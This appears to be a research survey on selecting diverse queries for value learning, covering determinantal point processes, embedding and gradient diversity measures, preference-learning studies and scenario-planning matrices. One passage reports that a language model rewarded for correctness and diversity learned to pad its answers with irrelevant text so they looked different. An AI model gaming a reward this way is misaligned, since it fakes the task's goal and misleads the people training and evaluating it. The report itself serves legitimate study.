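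The usual shortcut is a greedy search, which at each step adds the candidate that gives the largest volume. Adding a candidate multiplies the determinant by the squared distance from the tip of its arrow to the space that the chosen arrows span. Starting from A, that squared distance is 0.19 for B and 0.99 for C, so the search adds C.

This resembles farthest-first traversal but measures distance differently. Farthest-first traversal might well pick a candidate that points midway between two perpendicular arrows, because it is 45 degrees from both. But that candidate lies in the plane the two arrows span, so adding it would reduce the volume to zero.

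When choosing *k* queries, greedy search can fall short of the best determinant by a factor that grows roughly like *k* raised to a multiple of *k*. Bıyık and colleagues devised a slower algorithm that always comes within a factor of *e*^*k* of the best. For ten queries that factor is about 22,000, but the determinant is a product of ten factors, so the loss is at most a factor of about 2.7 per query.

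For some objectives, greedy search has a much better guarantee. It reaches at least 63 percent (1 − 1/*e*) of the best possible value, as it does for probability cover. This holds if the objective starts at zero, never falls when a query is added, and has diminishing returns, meaning that a query adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. The logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, but it can fall. Adding C to A lowers it from 0 to −0.01, and adding B instead lowers it to −1.66. With arrows of length 1 it never rises above zero, so a guarantee of 63 percent of the best value would be meaningless.

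The guarantee does hold for log det(*L*_A + *I*), where *I* is the identity matrix, which adds 1 to every candidate's similarity to itself. A alone then scores 0.69, A with B scores 1.16, and A with C scores 1.38. However, the 63 percent applies to the logarithm, so if the best set had a determinant of 22,000, greedy search would be guaranteed only to find a set with a determinant of at least about 560.

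### Choosing preference queries for robots

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use a DPP to choose the questions from which a robot learns what people want. Each query shows two short movements of the robot and asks which is better. The value model is linear: it describes a movement by a few features, such as speed or distance to an obstacle, and adds them up with unknown weights **w**. If **ψ** is the difference between the features of the two movements, the probability that the person prefers the first is

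P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−**w** · **ψ**))

The algorithm keeps a sample of 1,000 plausible weightings and updates it after each batch of answers. It chooses queries in batches because choosing them one at a time would make the person wait after each answer while everything is recomputed.

The quality score of a query is its mutual information, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. Suppose half the plausible weightings give the first movement a 90 percent chance of being preferred, and the other half give it 10 percent. The answer then reduces that uncertainty by 0.53 bits on average. If all the weightings give the first movement a 90 percent chance, or all give it 50 percent, the answer provides no information about the weights, because its probability is the same under every weighting.

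The similarity of two queries depends on the distance between their feature differences:

*S*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖**ψ**ᵢ − **ψ**ⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

This is a Gaussian kernel, where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. To choose σ, Biyik and colleagues consider random points in a unit cube with one dimension per feature, using one point for each query in a batch. They set σ to the typical distance between the two closest points, and γ to 1. With greedy search, only the ratio of γ to α matters, because raising every determinant to the same power does not change which is largest.

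Biyik and colleagues tested the method in five simulations: a robot arm reaching for an object, a car in traffic, a robot tossing an object into a basket, a spacecraft landing on the moon, and a swimming robot. For each, they generated 500,000 pairs of random movements, kept the 200 with the highest mutual information, and chose ten of those per batch. They also generated 100 random sets of true weights, and for each set a simulated user answered 60 queries, or 90 for the lander. They ranked six methods by the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weights, taken over the whole course of learning.

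| Rank | Method | How it chooses ten queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPP | Greedy search for the largest determinant |
| 2 | Successive elimination | Find the two closest queries, discard the less informative one, and repeat until ten are left |
| 3 | Simulated annealing | Search by random changes for the batch with the most joint information |
| 4 | Boundary medoids | K-medoids among the queries on the outer edge of the 200 |
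| 5 | Medoids | K-medoids among all 200 |
| 6 | Top ten | Take the ten most informative queries, however similar |

The DPP was significantly better than every other batch method (p < 0.005) on every task except the lander, where successive elimination did best. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues reported a similar result for four robotics tasks, where the DPP was significantly better than four other methods in all but one comparison. Simulated annealing tries to maximize the joint information of the batch directly, while the DPP uses the determinant as a proxy for it. Simulated annealing still did worse when it was given only as much time as the slowest of the other methods, so the DPP's advantage is probably that it is easy to search.

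The batch methods took about 3 to 4 seconds per query, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for choosing queries one at a time. This somewhat overstates their speed advantage, because they chose from a ready-made pool of movements, while the one-at-a-time method built its movements from scratch.

Biyik and colleagues also ran a study with ten people, each of whom answered 150 queries about driving and 150 about tossing. About 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving, and about 100 for tossing. The learned weights reflected real disagreements between participants. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another regarded some of the collisions as near misses. The simulated users never made mistakes, and the researchers chose the queries for the human study by successive elimination, with an older measure of informativeness. The human study therefore provides little evidence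 about how well DPP batches work with human respondents.

Biyik and colleagues point out that the pool need not contain any good behaviour, as long as it covers the space of features well, because comparing two poor movements also reveals the reward weights. This is true when the reward is linear in the right features. If people's values were linear in known features, a team could ask only about mild futures and extrapolate to extreme ones, but that is hard to believe because moral systems disagree in extreme cases.

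The second is that the quality score depends on the model's existing uncertainty. Suppose two futures differ only in whether later generations can reverse them, and no feature records this difference. Then **ψ** is zero, every weighting gives each answer a 50% probability, and the mutual information is zero. Any batch containing this query would have a determinant of zero, so the algorithm would never select it.

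Bıyık and colleagues offered a partial remedy in 2019. An algorithm that scores queries by uncertainty can keep choosing queries near one disagreement it has already found and miss others. The researchers therefore drew part of each batch from a second DPP with γ set to zero, which spreads queries without regard to the scores. They also conditioned both DPPs on the queries already answered, so that new queries differ from old ones as well as from each other. This would help with a value model that is confidently wrong about some region of the feature space, but not with a difference that the features leave out.

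### Volume and average distance

A simpler measure of a set's diversity is the average distance between its members, but this can favor sets that repeat the same futures. Suppose four futures lie on a scale of surveillance from 0 to 1. If they are evenly spaced from one end to the other, their average distance is 0.56. If two identical futures sit at each end, the average rises to 0.67, although the team would be asking only two different questions. The determinant of the second set is zero because it contains duplicates.

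In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared average distance with the determinant by using each as a bonus in training. They trained a language model to recommend a city to visit and then sampled 100 answers. When trained on quality alone, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times. With a bonus for average distance, it recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times and named only two other cities. With a bonus for the determinant, it named eleven cities, although 45 of the answers were Budapest.

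A team could use such a model to write a more varied candidate pool, but it would have to watch for padding. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers and for diversity, it learned to add irrelevant text after the correct answer, which made its responses look more different from one another. They avoided this by having a reward model score the whole response. A model writing futures might similarly add irrelevant details.

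Their bonus used log det(*L* + *I*) rather than log det(*L*) because the logarithm of a determinant close to zero is a very large negative number, which destabilizes training. When they reduced the weight on *I* from 1 to 0.1 on one instruction-following task, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

### The link to experimental design

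Statisticians used determinants to choose questions long before machine-learning researchers did. Suppose a rating equals **z** · **θ** plus random noise, where **z** lists a future's features and **θ** holds the unknown weights. After *n* answers, the information matrix is

*M* = **z**₁**z**₁ᵀ + … + **z**ₙ**z**ₙᵀ

The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid whose volume shrinks as det(*M*) grows. A D-optimal design is a set of questions that maximizes det(*M*).

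Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with 90 vectors in three dimensions. Forty point almost along the x-axis, forty along the y-axis and ten along the z-axis. Chen and colleagues compare two strategies, one that gives every vector the same weight and one that chooses the weights that maximize the determinant. For each strategy, they calculate the average reward of the weighted vectors when the reward lies along each axis, or along all three equally. Ignoring the small noise in the vectors, the determinant is largest when each axis gets a third of the total weight, and the rewards follow directly. The last two columns of the table show the standard error of the estimated value in each direction when the same weights are applied to a survey with 90 answers. The error is given as a multiple of the noise in a single answer.

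| Reward direction | Average reward, equal weights | Average reward, largest determinant | Standard error, equal weights | Standard error, largest determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| y | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| z | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| All three equally | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Balanced coverage does slightly worse in the common directions but much better in the rare one. The worst average reward triples, and the worst standard error falls by over 40 percent. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the weights that maximize the determinant also minimize the largest error variance of the predictions across all candidates.

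A limit on the worst error is useful when an optimizer will search the value model, but this limit covers only the candidates in the pool and assumes that the linear model is correct. The standard error grows in proportion to distance, so a future ten times as far along the z-axis as any candidate has ten times the standard error.

### More queries than directions

Chen and colleagues treat the determinant of *M*, which has one row per feature, as equal to the determinant of the similarity matrix, which has one row per query. The two are equal only when there are as many queries as features. With more queries than features, det(*M*) can keep growing, but the determinant of the similarity matrix is always zero, just as the box formed by any three arrows in a plane has zero volume.

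The 81 configurations from the earlier example reach this limit quickly. Suppose a team describes each one by twelve features, one for each level of each factor, set to 1 if the level is present and 0 if not. Each configuration has exactly one level of each factor, so the features span only nine independent directions. With the arrows scaled to length 1, a set of nine in which any two configurations share exactly one level has a determinant of 0.30, the largest possible for nine. Greedy search does not find such a set because, like farthest-first traversal, it starts with three configurations that share no level. Every set of ten has a determinant of zero, so a DPP gives a well-spread set of ten the same zero probability as ten nearly identical configurations.

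There are two common ways around this. One is to use a Gaussian kernel, which gives any set of distinct points a determinant above zero. Biyik and colleagues needed something like this because they chose batches of ten in tasks with three to six features. The other is to add the identity matrix, which preserves the link to experimental design because the determinants of *M* + *I* and *L*_A + *I* are equal for any number of queries.

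Neither method accounts for a feature the team left out, such as reversibility. Even with a Gaussian kernel, a plain DPP never selects two futures with identical features, whereas random selection occasionally would. With the identity matrix added, such a pair scores 3, compared with 4 for two futures with perpendicular features, so the team might ask about both. If the two answers were opposite, the team would at least have a warning that its features leave something out.

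## Diversity of text queries in embedding space

K-center, k-medoids and DPPs all start from a table of distances or similarities. When the queries are written scenarios, a team has to get that table from a language model. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different results about which futures are alike, so the choice of representation may matter as much as the choice of selection rule.

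### Three representations of a text

Text embeddings most often come from an encoder, a language model that reads a text and outputs a single list of numbers. The encoder splits the text into words or pieces of words, computes a list for each one based on that piece and the text around it, and often averages these lists to get the embedding.

A gradient embedding lists the direction and size of the small change that training on one more text would make to each of a model's internal weights. Two texts with the same gradient would change the model in the same way, even if they share no words. BADGE, a selection method from 2019, uses these embeddings to choose examples. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) adapts BADGE to language models.

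1. The model writes an answer to each candidate question.
2. The algorithm treats that answer as correct and computes the gradient for the model's last layer.
3. A random projection shortens the gradients while roughly preserving the distances between them.
4. An approximate draw from a fixed-size DPP picks candidates with long gradients that point in different directions.

A long gradient means that the model is unsure of its own answer. Suppose a value model has a linear last layer and predicts choices with the logistic formula used earlier for robots. If **ψ** is the difference between the embeddings of the two futures in a query, and *p* is the probability of the answer the model rates as more likely, then the gradient lies along **ψ** and has length (1 − *p*)‖**ψ**‖. A query with *p* = 0.5 therefore has a gradient five times as long as one with *p* = 0.9 and the same **ψ**.

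The third representation comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an embedding from a few active units out of a very large number. An ordinary embedding mixes many factors together across all its numbers. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) chooses training images using an autoencoder that keeps only the *k* strongest units for each image, which makes it possible to count how common each unit is in a pool. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of text in a similar way in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, and models trained on their selections outperformed models trained on data chosen by other methods.

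### Two futures one word apart

Consider three short descriptions.

| | Description |
|---|---|
| A | A council runs the city, and later generations can replace it. |
| B | A council runs the city, and later generations cannot replace it. |
| C | Grandma says folk pick new bosses whenever the old lot let them down. |

A and C describe much the same political arrangement, and B describes its opposite. One of the simplest embeddings has one number for each word, set to 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. A and B share 10 of their 11 words, so their similarity is 0.91. A and C share only "the", so their similarity is 0.08. A DPP that chooses two of the three would choose A and B together 8 percent of the time, while random selection would choose them a third of the time. The DPP therefore rarely chooses the one pair that the team could use to learn whether people care about being able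 to replace the council.

An encoder does better because it processes words in context. It should move C closer to A and may move B further away. But A may still end up closer to B than to C, and a single "cannot" has even less influence on the average in a 200-word scenario.

Gradients have the same problem. If a query asks people to choose between A and B, and the value model's embeddings of the two are nearly the same, then **ψ** is short and the gradient is even shorter, so BADGE will tend not to select the query. If the team instead writes two queries, one comparing A with a third future and the other comparing B with that same future, the two gradients are nearly identical and BADGE treats the queries as duplicates.

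A sparse autoencoder could separate A from B if one of its units responded to permanence. However, it is trained to reconstruct embeddings, and missing a difference that barely changes the embedding adds little to its error, so training is unlikely to produce a unit for that difference.

Determinants offer some hope here, because they can magnify small differences in a direction that no query has used yet. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, score each candidate by how much it would increase the determinant of the texts already selected:

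score = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ² / (*σ*ᵢ² + *λ*)

Here *z*ᵢ is how far the candidate extends in direction *i*, *σ*ᵢ² is the share of the selected texts' total squared length in that direction, and *λ* is a small constant. Suppose the embedding has 1,000 directions, *λ* is 0.00001, and the selected texts are spread evenly over every direction except one, which represents permanence. An ordinary candidate scores about 1,000. A candidate with 1 percent of its squared length in the permanence direction gets another 1,000 from that direction. But a candidate would get the same bonus for a rare typographical habit that had its own direction.

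### Moral differences inside an embedding

For *Morality is Contextual* (2025), Morlat, Nahon and colleagues wrote 300 one-sentence scenarios covering six kinds of action, including euthanasia, stealing and killing to protect someone, and 101 people answered "blame", "neutral" or "support" to a share of them. The researchers then used a language model to reduce each scenario to its main action, embedded these short phrases and clustered them. The clusters matched the six actions well, scoring up to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level.

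Morlat and colleagues deliberately removed the context to get clusters of that kind. But people's judgments depend heavily on context. When a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night, 59 percent of respondents support him and 18 percent blame him. Euthanasia scenarios that mention explicit consent tend to fall in a group that people support, while others fall in groups with different verdicts. A team that selected one query per action cluster would miss these differences. Morlat and colleagues recover them by clustering a second time, on the judgments, which is only possible once people have answered.

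The missing information may well be present in the model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds that a simple linear test can read moral foundations (categories of moral concern from psychology, such as care and fairness) from a language model's internal numbers. But the foundations are not the main source of variation in those numbers, so clustering without labels instead finds a general axis of how morally charged a text is. The study did not check whether this axis reflects morality or just emotion. Distance-based selection also works without labels, so it would presumably miss the moral foundations too.

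One remedy is to retrain the embedding on moral labels, as *MoralCLIP* (2025) does for CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one space. Ordinary CLIP showed little moral clustering. Given a caption containing the word "historic", it retrieved black-and-white historical photographs, while the retrained model retrieved images about care and human connection. Retraining helps with the moral categories in the labels, but a team would have to think of permanence before labeling for it.

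### Varied characters and varied reasoning

In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings or gradients give a more useful measure of diversity. They trained over 300 language models on different sets of machine-written problems, keeping the sets' size and quality constant, and compared each set's diversity with the trained model's performance on unfamiliar tests.

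They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of truly different items in a set. It is calculated by rescaling the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix to add up to 1, computing their entropy and raising *e* to that power. The score is about 2.1 for the three futures in the earlier DPP example, two near-duplicates about surveillance and one about long lives.

When Jung and colleagues computed the score from gradients, its rank correlation with performance on mathematics problems was 0.90. It was 0.75 when they instead used an encoder 14 times the size of the model that supplied the gradients. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlations were much closer, at 0.89 with gradients and 0.84 with the encoder.

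They also built two sets of problems to find out why the measures differ. For both, a language model wrote new problems from existing ones and a persona, a short description of a character. One set used many source problems and few personas, and the other did the reverse. These are the results for samples of 10,000 problems.

| | Source problems | Personas | Gradient diversity | Embedding diversity | Performance on unfamiliar tests |
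|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning | 10,000 | 100 | 63.2 | 22.0 | 54.8 |
| Varied personas | 100 | 10,000 | 51.9 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The worse set scored as more diverse in embedding space because its problems covered more topics and used more varied phrasing. A pool of futures could also score as diverse while repeating itself, for example if a fisherman, a nurse and a retired judge each describe the same society. Gradients might reveal the repetition, but mathematics suits them because every problem comes with a worked solution. A team that has not yet asked anyone about its futures would have to use the value model's own predictions instead.

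### The log-determinant distance

The determinant of a similarity matrix measures how varied a set is, but it shrinks or grows with the number of items, so it cannot directly compare sets of different sizes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, solve this by comparing a dataset with a reference set of *N* random points spread over a sphere, which they treat as maximally diverse. If *L* is the dataset's similarity matrix and *R* is the reference set's, the log-determinant distance is

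LDD = (1/*N*) log( det *R* / det *L* )

A smaller distance means a more diverse dataset. In the example with two near-duplicates, det *L* is 0.188. If the reference items had no similarity to one another, det *R* would be 1 and the distance would be 0.56. Replacing one of the near-duplicates with a future that has a similarity of 0.1 to the others would reduce the distance to 0.01.

Wang and colleagues computed the distance for nine instruction datasets, which are collections of requests and good responses, and fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on each. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each fine-tuned model's responses to those of an older model. The correlation between distance and this win rate was −0.85 when they represented the data by gradients, but distances based on two kinds of embedding did not usefully predict the win rate.

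The small number of datasets (nine) and GPT-4's bias toward long responses complicate the result. This became clear when Wang and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from each of two datasets of about 50,000: Alpaca, which is repetitive, and UltraChat, which is more varied.

| How they selected the examples | Win rate, Alpaca | Win rate, UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 18% | 57% |
| DPP on encoder embeddings | 20% | 58% |
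| DPP on gradients scaled to length 1 | 26% | 58% |
| DPP on unscaled gradients | 8% | 54% |
| Longest responses | 39% | 64% |

Selecting the longest responses beat every pure diversity method. Unscaled gradients did badly on Alpaca, where the resulting model gave very short responses. Scaled gradients helped on the repetitive dataset but made little difference on the varied one. Wang and colleagues conclude that random selection may be good enough for a varied dataset once duplicates are removed. A team could therefore use the log-determinant distance to decide whether careful selection is worth the effort.

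Other studies found modest gains from diversity. Ma and colleagues selected half of a large collection of web pages to train a small language model. Their selection had a Vendi score 21 percent higher than a random half, but the resulting model's accuracy on test questions was only 0.5 percentage points higher. When they kept 40 percent of the pages, the gain was 1.25 points. Kessler and colleagues used BADGE to choose examples from which a stronger model wrote new training problems for a student model. BADGE did little better than random selection, and choosing the examples the student was most uncertain about worked best. They suspect that the rewriting step is noisy and that diverse selection makes the noise worse.

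### Why model-written scenarios repeat themselves

A language model asked for a thousand varied futures is likely to produce far fewer than a thousand distinct ideas. It writes by sampling from a probability distribution, and the same prompt gives the same distribution. If the team sends each request separately, the model also has no record of what it has already written.

Suppose five premises each have a 10 percent chance of appearing, and a thousand others share the remaining 50 percent equally. A hundred requests would produce about 54 different premises. A thousand requests would produce about 400, but roughly half the texts would still be about those five.

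Training a model for quality alone can make its answers even less varied. If one answer scores slightly higher than the rest, this training rewards the model for giving it every time. That is probably why the model that Chen and colleagues trained this way nearly always recommended Tokyo.

Jung and colleagues measured the effect of repetition indirectly, through test scores. They generated up to 100,000 mathematics problems by showing a language model five random examples and asking for a new one. The benefit of extra problems faded between 50,000 and 100,000. Adding a persona to each prompt gave better results below 5,000 problems, but the advantage soon disappeared and performance levelled off at about what plain prompting could achieve.

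A persona list gives levels for one factor, who the problem is about. A team writing futures could draw levels for several factors at random and tell the model to use them. With the four factors from the earlier example, each of the 81 configurations would then appear about equally often, including those the model would rarely choose unprompted. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their random pairs of values.

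This ensures variety only in the factors on the list. The model still fills in everything else from its usual distribution. If it normally writes about societies that can reform themselves, most of the 81 configurations will describe such societies. Morlat and colleagues started from fixed actions and had GPT-4 write variants of each, but also rewrote some by hand to make them more diverse.

Another approach is to let the model repeat itself and discard the repeats. Jung and colleagues clustered their existing problems by gradient, generated new ones, and kept only those that fell in the smallest clusters. Repeating this loop kept improving results well beyond 100,000 problems, and they eventually built a set of a million. Using the same loop for futures would require a representation that puts a reformable society and a permanent one in different clusters.

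### Selection in preference training

Three studies from 2026 tested whether choosing comparisons carefully improves training on preferences, and they seem to disagree.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models respond to each prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs of responses. A value model predicted the quality of each response and estimated its own uncertainty, a selection rule picked one pair, and a language model judged which response was better. The researchers then used these comparisons to train a new value model, which they tested on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and a chatbot, which they tested on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. They trained the chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate value model.

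| Rule | Pair it selects | Chatbot gain | Value model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from one large and one small model, always the same two | 0.137 | 0.100 |
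| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | Two responses that may each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | One response that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues introduced DRTS and DeltaUCB, which both select for large gaps in quality. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better chatbot than 60,000 chosen at random. On this basis, they claim that one-sixth of the data is enough to train a chatbot. The value model, however, needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on a full dataset chosen without active selection, a saving of about a third.

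InfoMax, which selects only for uncertainty, produced a worse chatbot than random selection did. Its value model was better by 0.019, but Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as insignificant. DeltaQwen produced the best chatbot and by far the worst value model. They attribute the poor value model to a lack of diversity, since DeltaQwen's comparisons always involve the same two models. They also take random selection's good performance as a sign that value models need diversity more than large gaps in quality.

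In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection over random selection. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, collecting new comparisons between the model's own responses during training. Their active method picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted gap in quality. It took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection and rarely gave higher win rates.

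They also found that win rates can be misleading. When a small, weak reward model was the judge, trained models often won over 90 percent of comparisons with their earlier versions while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 points. Active selection prevented some of these drops in the most fragile model, Gemma-2B. In harmlessness training with two of the judges, Gemma-2B lost about 10 to 12 points on average with random selection but almost nothing with active selection.

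In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) select from a fixed collection of response pairs that people have already compared. They embed the texts with a frozen language model and train only a linear value model on top. Their greedy rule starts from each pair's estimated difference in value and the margin of error around it, and scores the pair by

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference|

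If a pair of responses has an estimate of 2.0 with a margin of error of 1.5, the better response is already clear and the score is −0.5. If a second pair has an estimate of 0.1 with a margin of 0.5, its score is 0.4, so the algorithm queries it first. D-optimal design, the determinant rule from statistics, does not use the estimate and may well select the first pair instead.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are *d* pairs that each reveal a different weight. All but one have a clear winner, and the options in that one differ in value by only *ε*. A rule that always picks the pair with the largest margin of error needs on the order of *d*/*ε*² answers, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about *d* + 1/*ε*². With *d* = 100 and *ε* = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

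On real comparisons, Zhao and Jun's rule predicted people's choices more accurately than random selection, D-optimal design and three other methods. D-optimal design did well early on but improved little after that. Zhao and Jun also used the value models to pick the best of eight new responses, which is a small-scale version of what an optimizer does. Their rule again did best according to two other reward models, although its advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

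Much of the disagreement between the three studies probably comes from what each one selects.

| Study | What the rule selects | Pool | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Two responses for every prompt | Responses from 30 models | A language model |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts, then pairs of responses | Responses from the model in training | Reward models and language models |
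| Zhao and Jun | Ready-made pairs | An existing dataset | People |

Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible responses, so it matters a lot which ones a selection rule picks. One model's responses to one prompt are much more alike, so the choice matters less. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that selecting from a pool helps only under some conditions, though in their case the repetitive pool benefited, because selection could remove the redundancy.

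Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one active method and no diversity-based ones, such as k-center or probability cover, so their negative result is little evidence about whether spreading queries out helps. Melikidze and colleagues don't test which topics to ask about, because their pipeline uses every prompt. Zhao and Jun's experiment is the closest match for a team choosing among futures, and in it a determinant-based rule worked well at first but poorly later.

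Zhao and Jun's greedy rule would still tend to neglect the choice between A and B. Both the margin of error and the estimated difference in value are proportional to the distance between the two embeddings, so a pair that the encoder barely distinguishes always has little remaining uncertainty. Their other algorithm aims to reduce the largest ratio of margin of error to difference in value, in which the distance cancels out. It could therefore give a pair with nearly identical embeddings as much weight as a pair with very different ones, provided the embeddings differ at all. However, they tested this algorithm only on artificial data.

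## Scenario axes and the two-by-two matrix

Foresight practitioners name their dimensions in advance. In the most common method for building scenarios, described by Roth et al. (2024), a team lists uncertain factors, picks the two most important, and crosses them to get a matrix with four quadrants and up to four scenarios. Attempts to work with three or more dimensions are rare.

### The procedure

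UNDP, the United Nations Development Programme, publishes a guide that follows these steps.

1. List the drivers of change, meaning the forces that could shape the future.
2. Rate each driver from 1 to 5 for impact and for certainty.
3. Choose two drivers that have high impact and low certainty and don't overlap in scope or effects.
4. Make each driver an axis, and name an extreme condition at each end.
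5. Write a story for each quadrant, bringing in the other drivers where they matter.

In UNDP's example, the axes are the pace of technological adoption and the level of social cohesion. Fast adoption with high cohesion gives "a thriving, inclusive digital society", and slow adoption with low cohesion gives "a divided, innovation-starved world". These would make poor queries because the word "thriving" would bias respondents, and almost everyone would prefer the first world to the second, so a value model would learn very little from their answers. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which pioneered scenario planning in business, generally avoided such pairs. As Wilkinson and Kupers put it in *Living in the Futures* (2013), "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell". A better query would describe how people live in each society and let the respondent judge.

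The ratings in step 2 also suit planning better than value learning. UNDP judges a driver's certainty largely by how far team members agree about what will happen. Value learning requires asking about futures we can't evaluate from people's known judgments, whether or not anyone can forecast those futures. If the whole team expected authorities to see everything, privacy would count as certain and would not become an axis, even if people disagreed strongly about whether they could accept such surveillance. Forecasts are also a poor guide because an optimizer may bring about something that nobody expected to happen by itself.

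### Four stories out of 81 configurations

The team with four factors might choose the distribution of wealth and privacy as its axes, with levels 1 and 3 as the poles. Of the 81 configurations, 45 have the middle level on at least one axis, so they match none of the four corners. The other 36 give each corner nine configurations, one for each combination of work and lifespan, and the storyteller picks one of the nine for each corner.

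The storyteller's habits then affect what the value model can learn. Suppose the storyteller keeps lifespans at about 80 years in every story and assumes that machines do nearly all the work wherever a few owners hold nearly everything. The ratings below are invented.

| Wealth (axis) | Privacy (axis) | Work (filled in) | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal | People decide | Most adults have paid jobs | 8 |
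| Roughly equal | Authorities see everything | Most adults have paid jobs | 5 |
| A few owners | People decide | Almost nobody does | 4 |
| A few owners | Authorities see everything | Almost nobody does | 1 |

Surveillance lowers the score by 3 points, and moving from the top two rows to the bottom two lowers it by 4. The 4-point drop could reflect a dislike of concentrated wealth or of life without work. A value model with a 4-point penalty for concentrated wealth would give 8 to an equal, private world in which almost nobody works, while a model with the same penalty for joblessness would give it 4. Both models fit the four answers perfectly.

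The four stories also cover the 81 configurations badly. Configuration 2-2-2-2 differs from every story on all four factors, so the covering radius is 4, the largest possible. Varying work and lifespan across the stories could reduce the radius to 3, but no lower, because four stories can include at most four of the nine combinations of work and lifespan. A configuration with one of the other five combinations and middle levels of wealth and privacy differs from every story on at least three factors. Three configurations, no two of which share a level on any factor, achieve a radius of 2 with one fewer query.

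### From Shell to Global Business Network

Some accounts credit the matrix to Pierre Wack, who helped develop scenario planning at Shell, and others to Jay Ogilvy, a co-founder of the consultancy Global Business Network. Wack certainly drew an early one. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes an experiment at Shell's French subsidiary that crossed the supply of natural gas (large or small) with the government's oil rules (liberalized or kept). He labels these the 1970 scenarios. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* dates the matrix to 1968 and adds that no surviving notes explain why Wack chose those axes.

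Wack had a low opinion of the result. Describing every quadrant in the detail of a normal plan would have almost quadrupled the work, and combining obvious uncertainties produced only simplistic strategies that conflicted with one another. A later set of four scenarios for the whole Shell group included a future without surprises, a tripling of the taxes that oil-producing governments took, slow economic growth, and a shift towards coal and nuclear power. Wack thought the set was internally consistent and covered a wide range of possible futures, but top managers could not base any decision on it.

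The planners made more progress when they studied the main actors. In all four scenarios, Iran's oil reserves would shrink rapidly relative to its production, so the planners concluded that Iran would try to raise prices instead of expanding production. For a value model, the actor to study is the optimizer, and a team could ask which futures the optimizer would have reason to choose.

Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work. They report that two-by-two matrices were never central to it, and that people associate them with Shell because of Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team in the early 1980s. According to strategy+business, Schwartz and another Shell veteran, Napier Collyns, later co-founded Global Business Network, where Schwartz promoted the matrix. The method that most practitioners now treat as standard resembles an early exercise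 that Wack found unhelpful. It may still be useful, but Shell's success is not good evidence for it.

### Grid or frames

Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found that even planners from the same school interpret the matrix in significantly different ways. They contrast two of these interpretations, the grid and the frames. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* illustrates the contrast with axis labels. A grid has poles such as yes and no, or on and off, while frames have poles such as more and less, or darker and lighter.

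With yes-or-no poles, every possible future belongs to exactly one quadrant. A team can then claim that its four stories leave nothing out, and that a plan that works in all four will work whatever happens. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* claims, more modestly, that the matrix ensures a policy is robust "within a range of environments".

Sorting all futures into four boxes is easy, but one story may not represent everything in its box. For example, a team could use the questions "Do most adults have paid jobs?" and "Do most people live past 100?" Every future would fit somewhere in this grid, but each box would contain both free societies and police states.

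When a team uses the quadrants as frames, each is a way of looking at a problem. The stories succeed if they change what readers notice, even if most possible futures resemble none of them. Using them this way doesn't require the four stories to cover the range of possible futures, so it gives no reason to expect a value model trained on them to be right about the futures in between.

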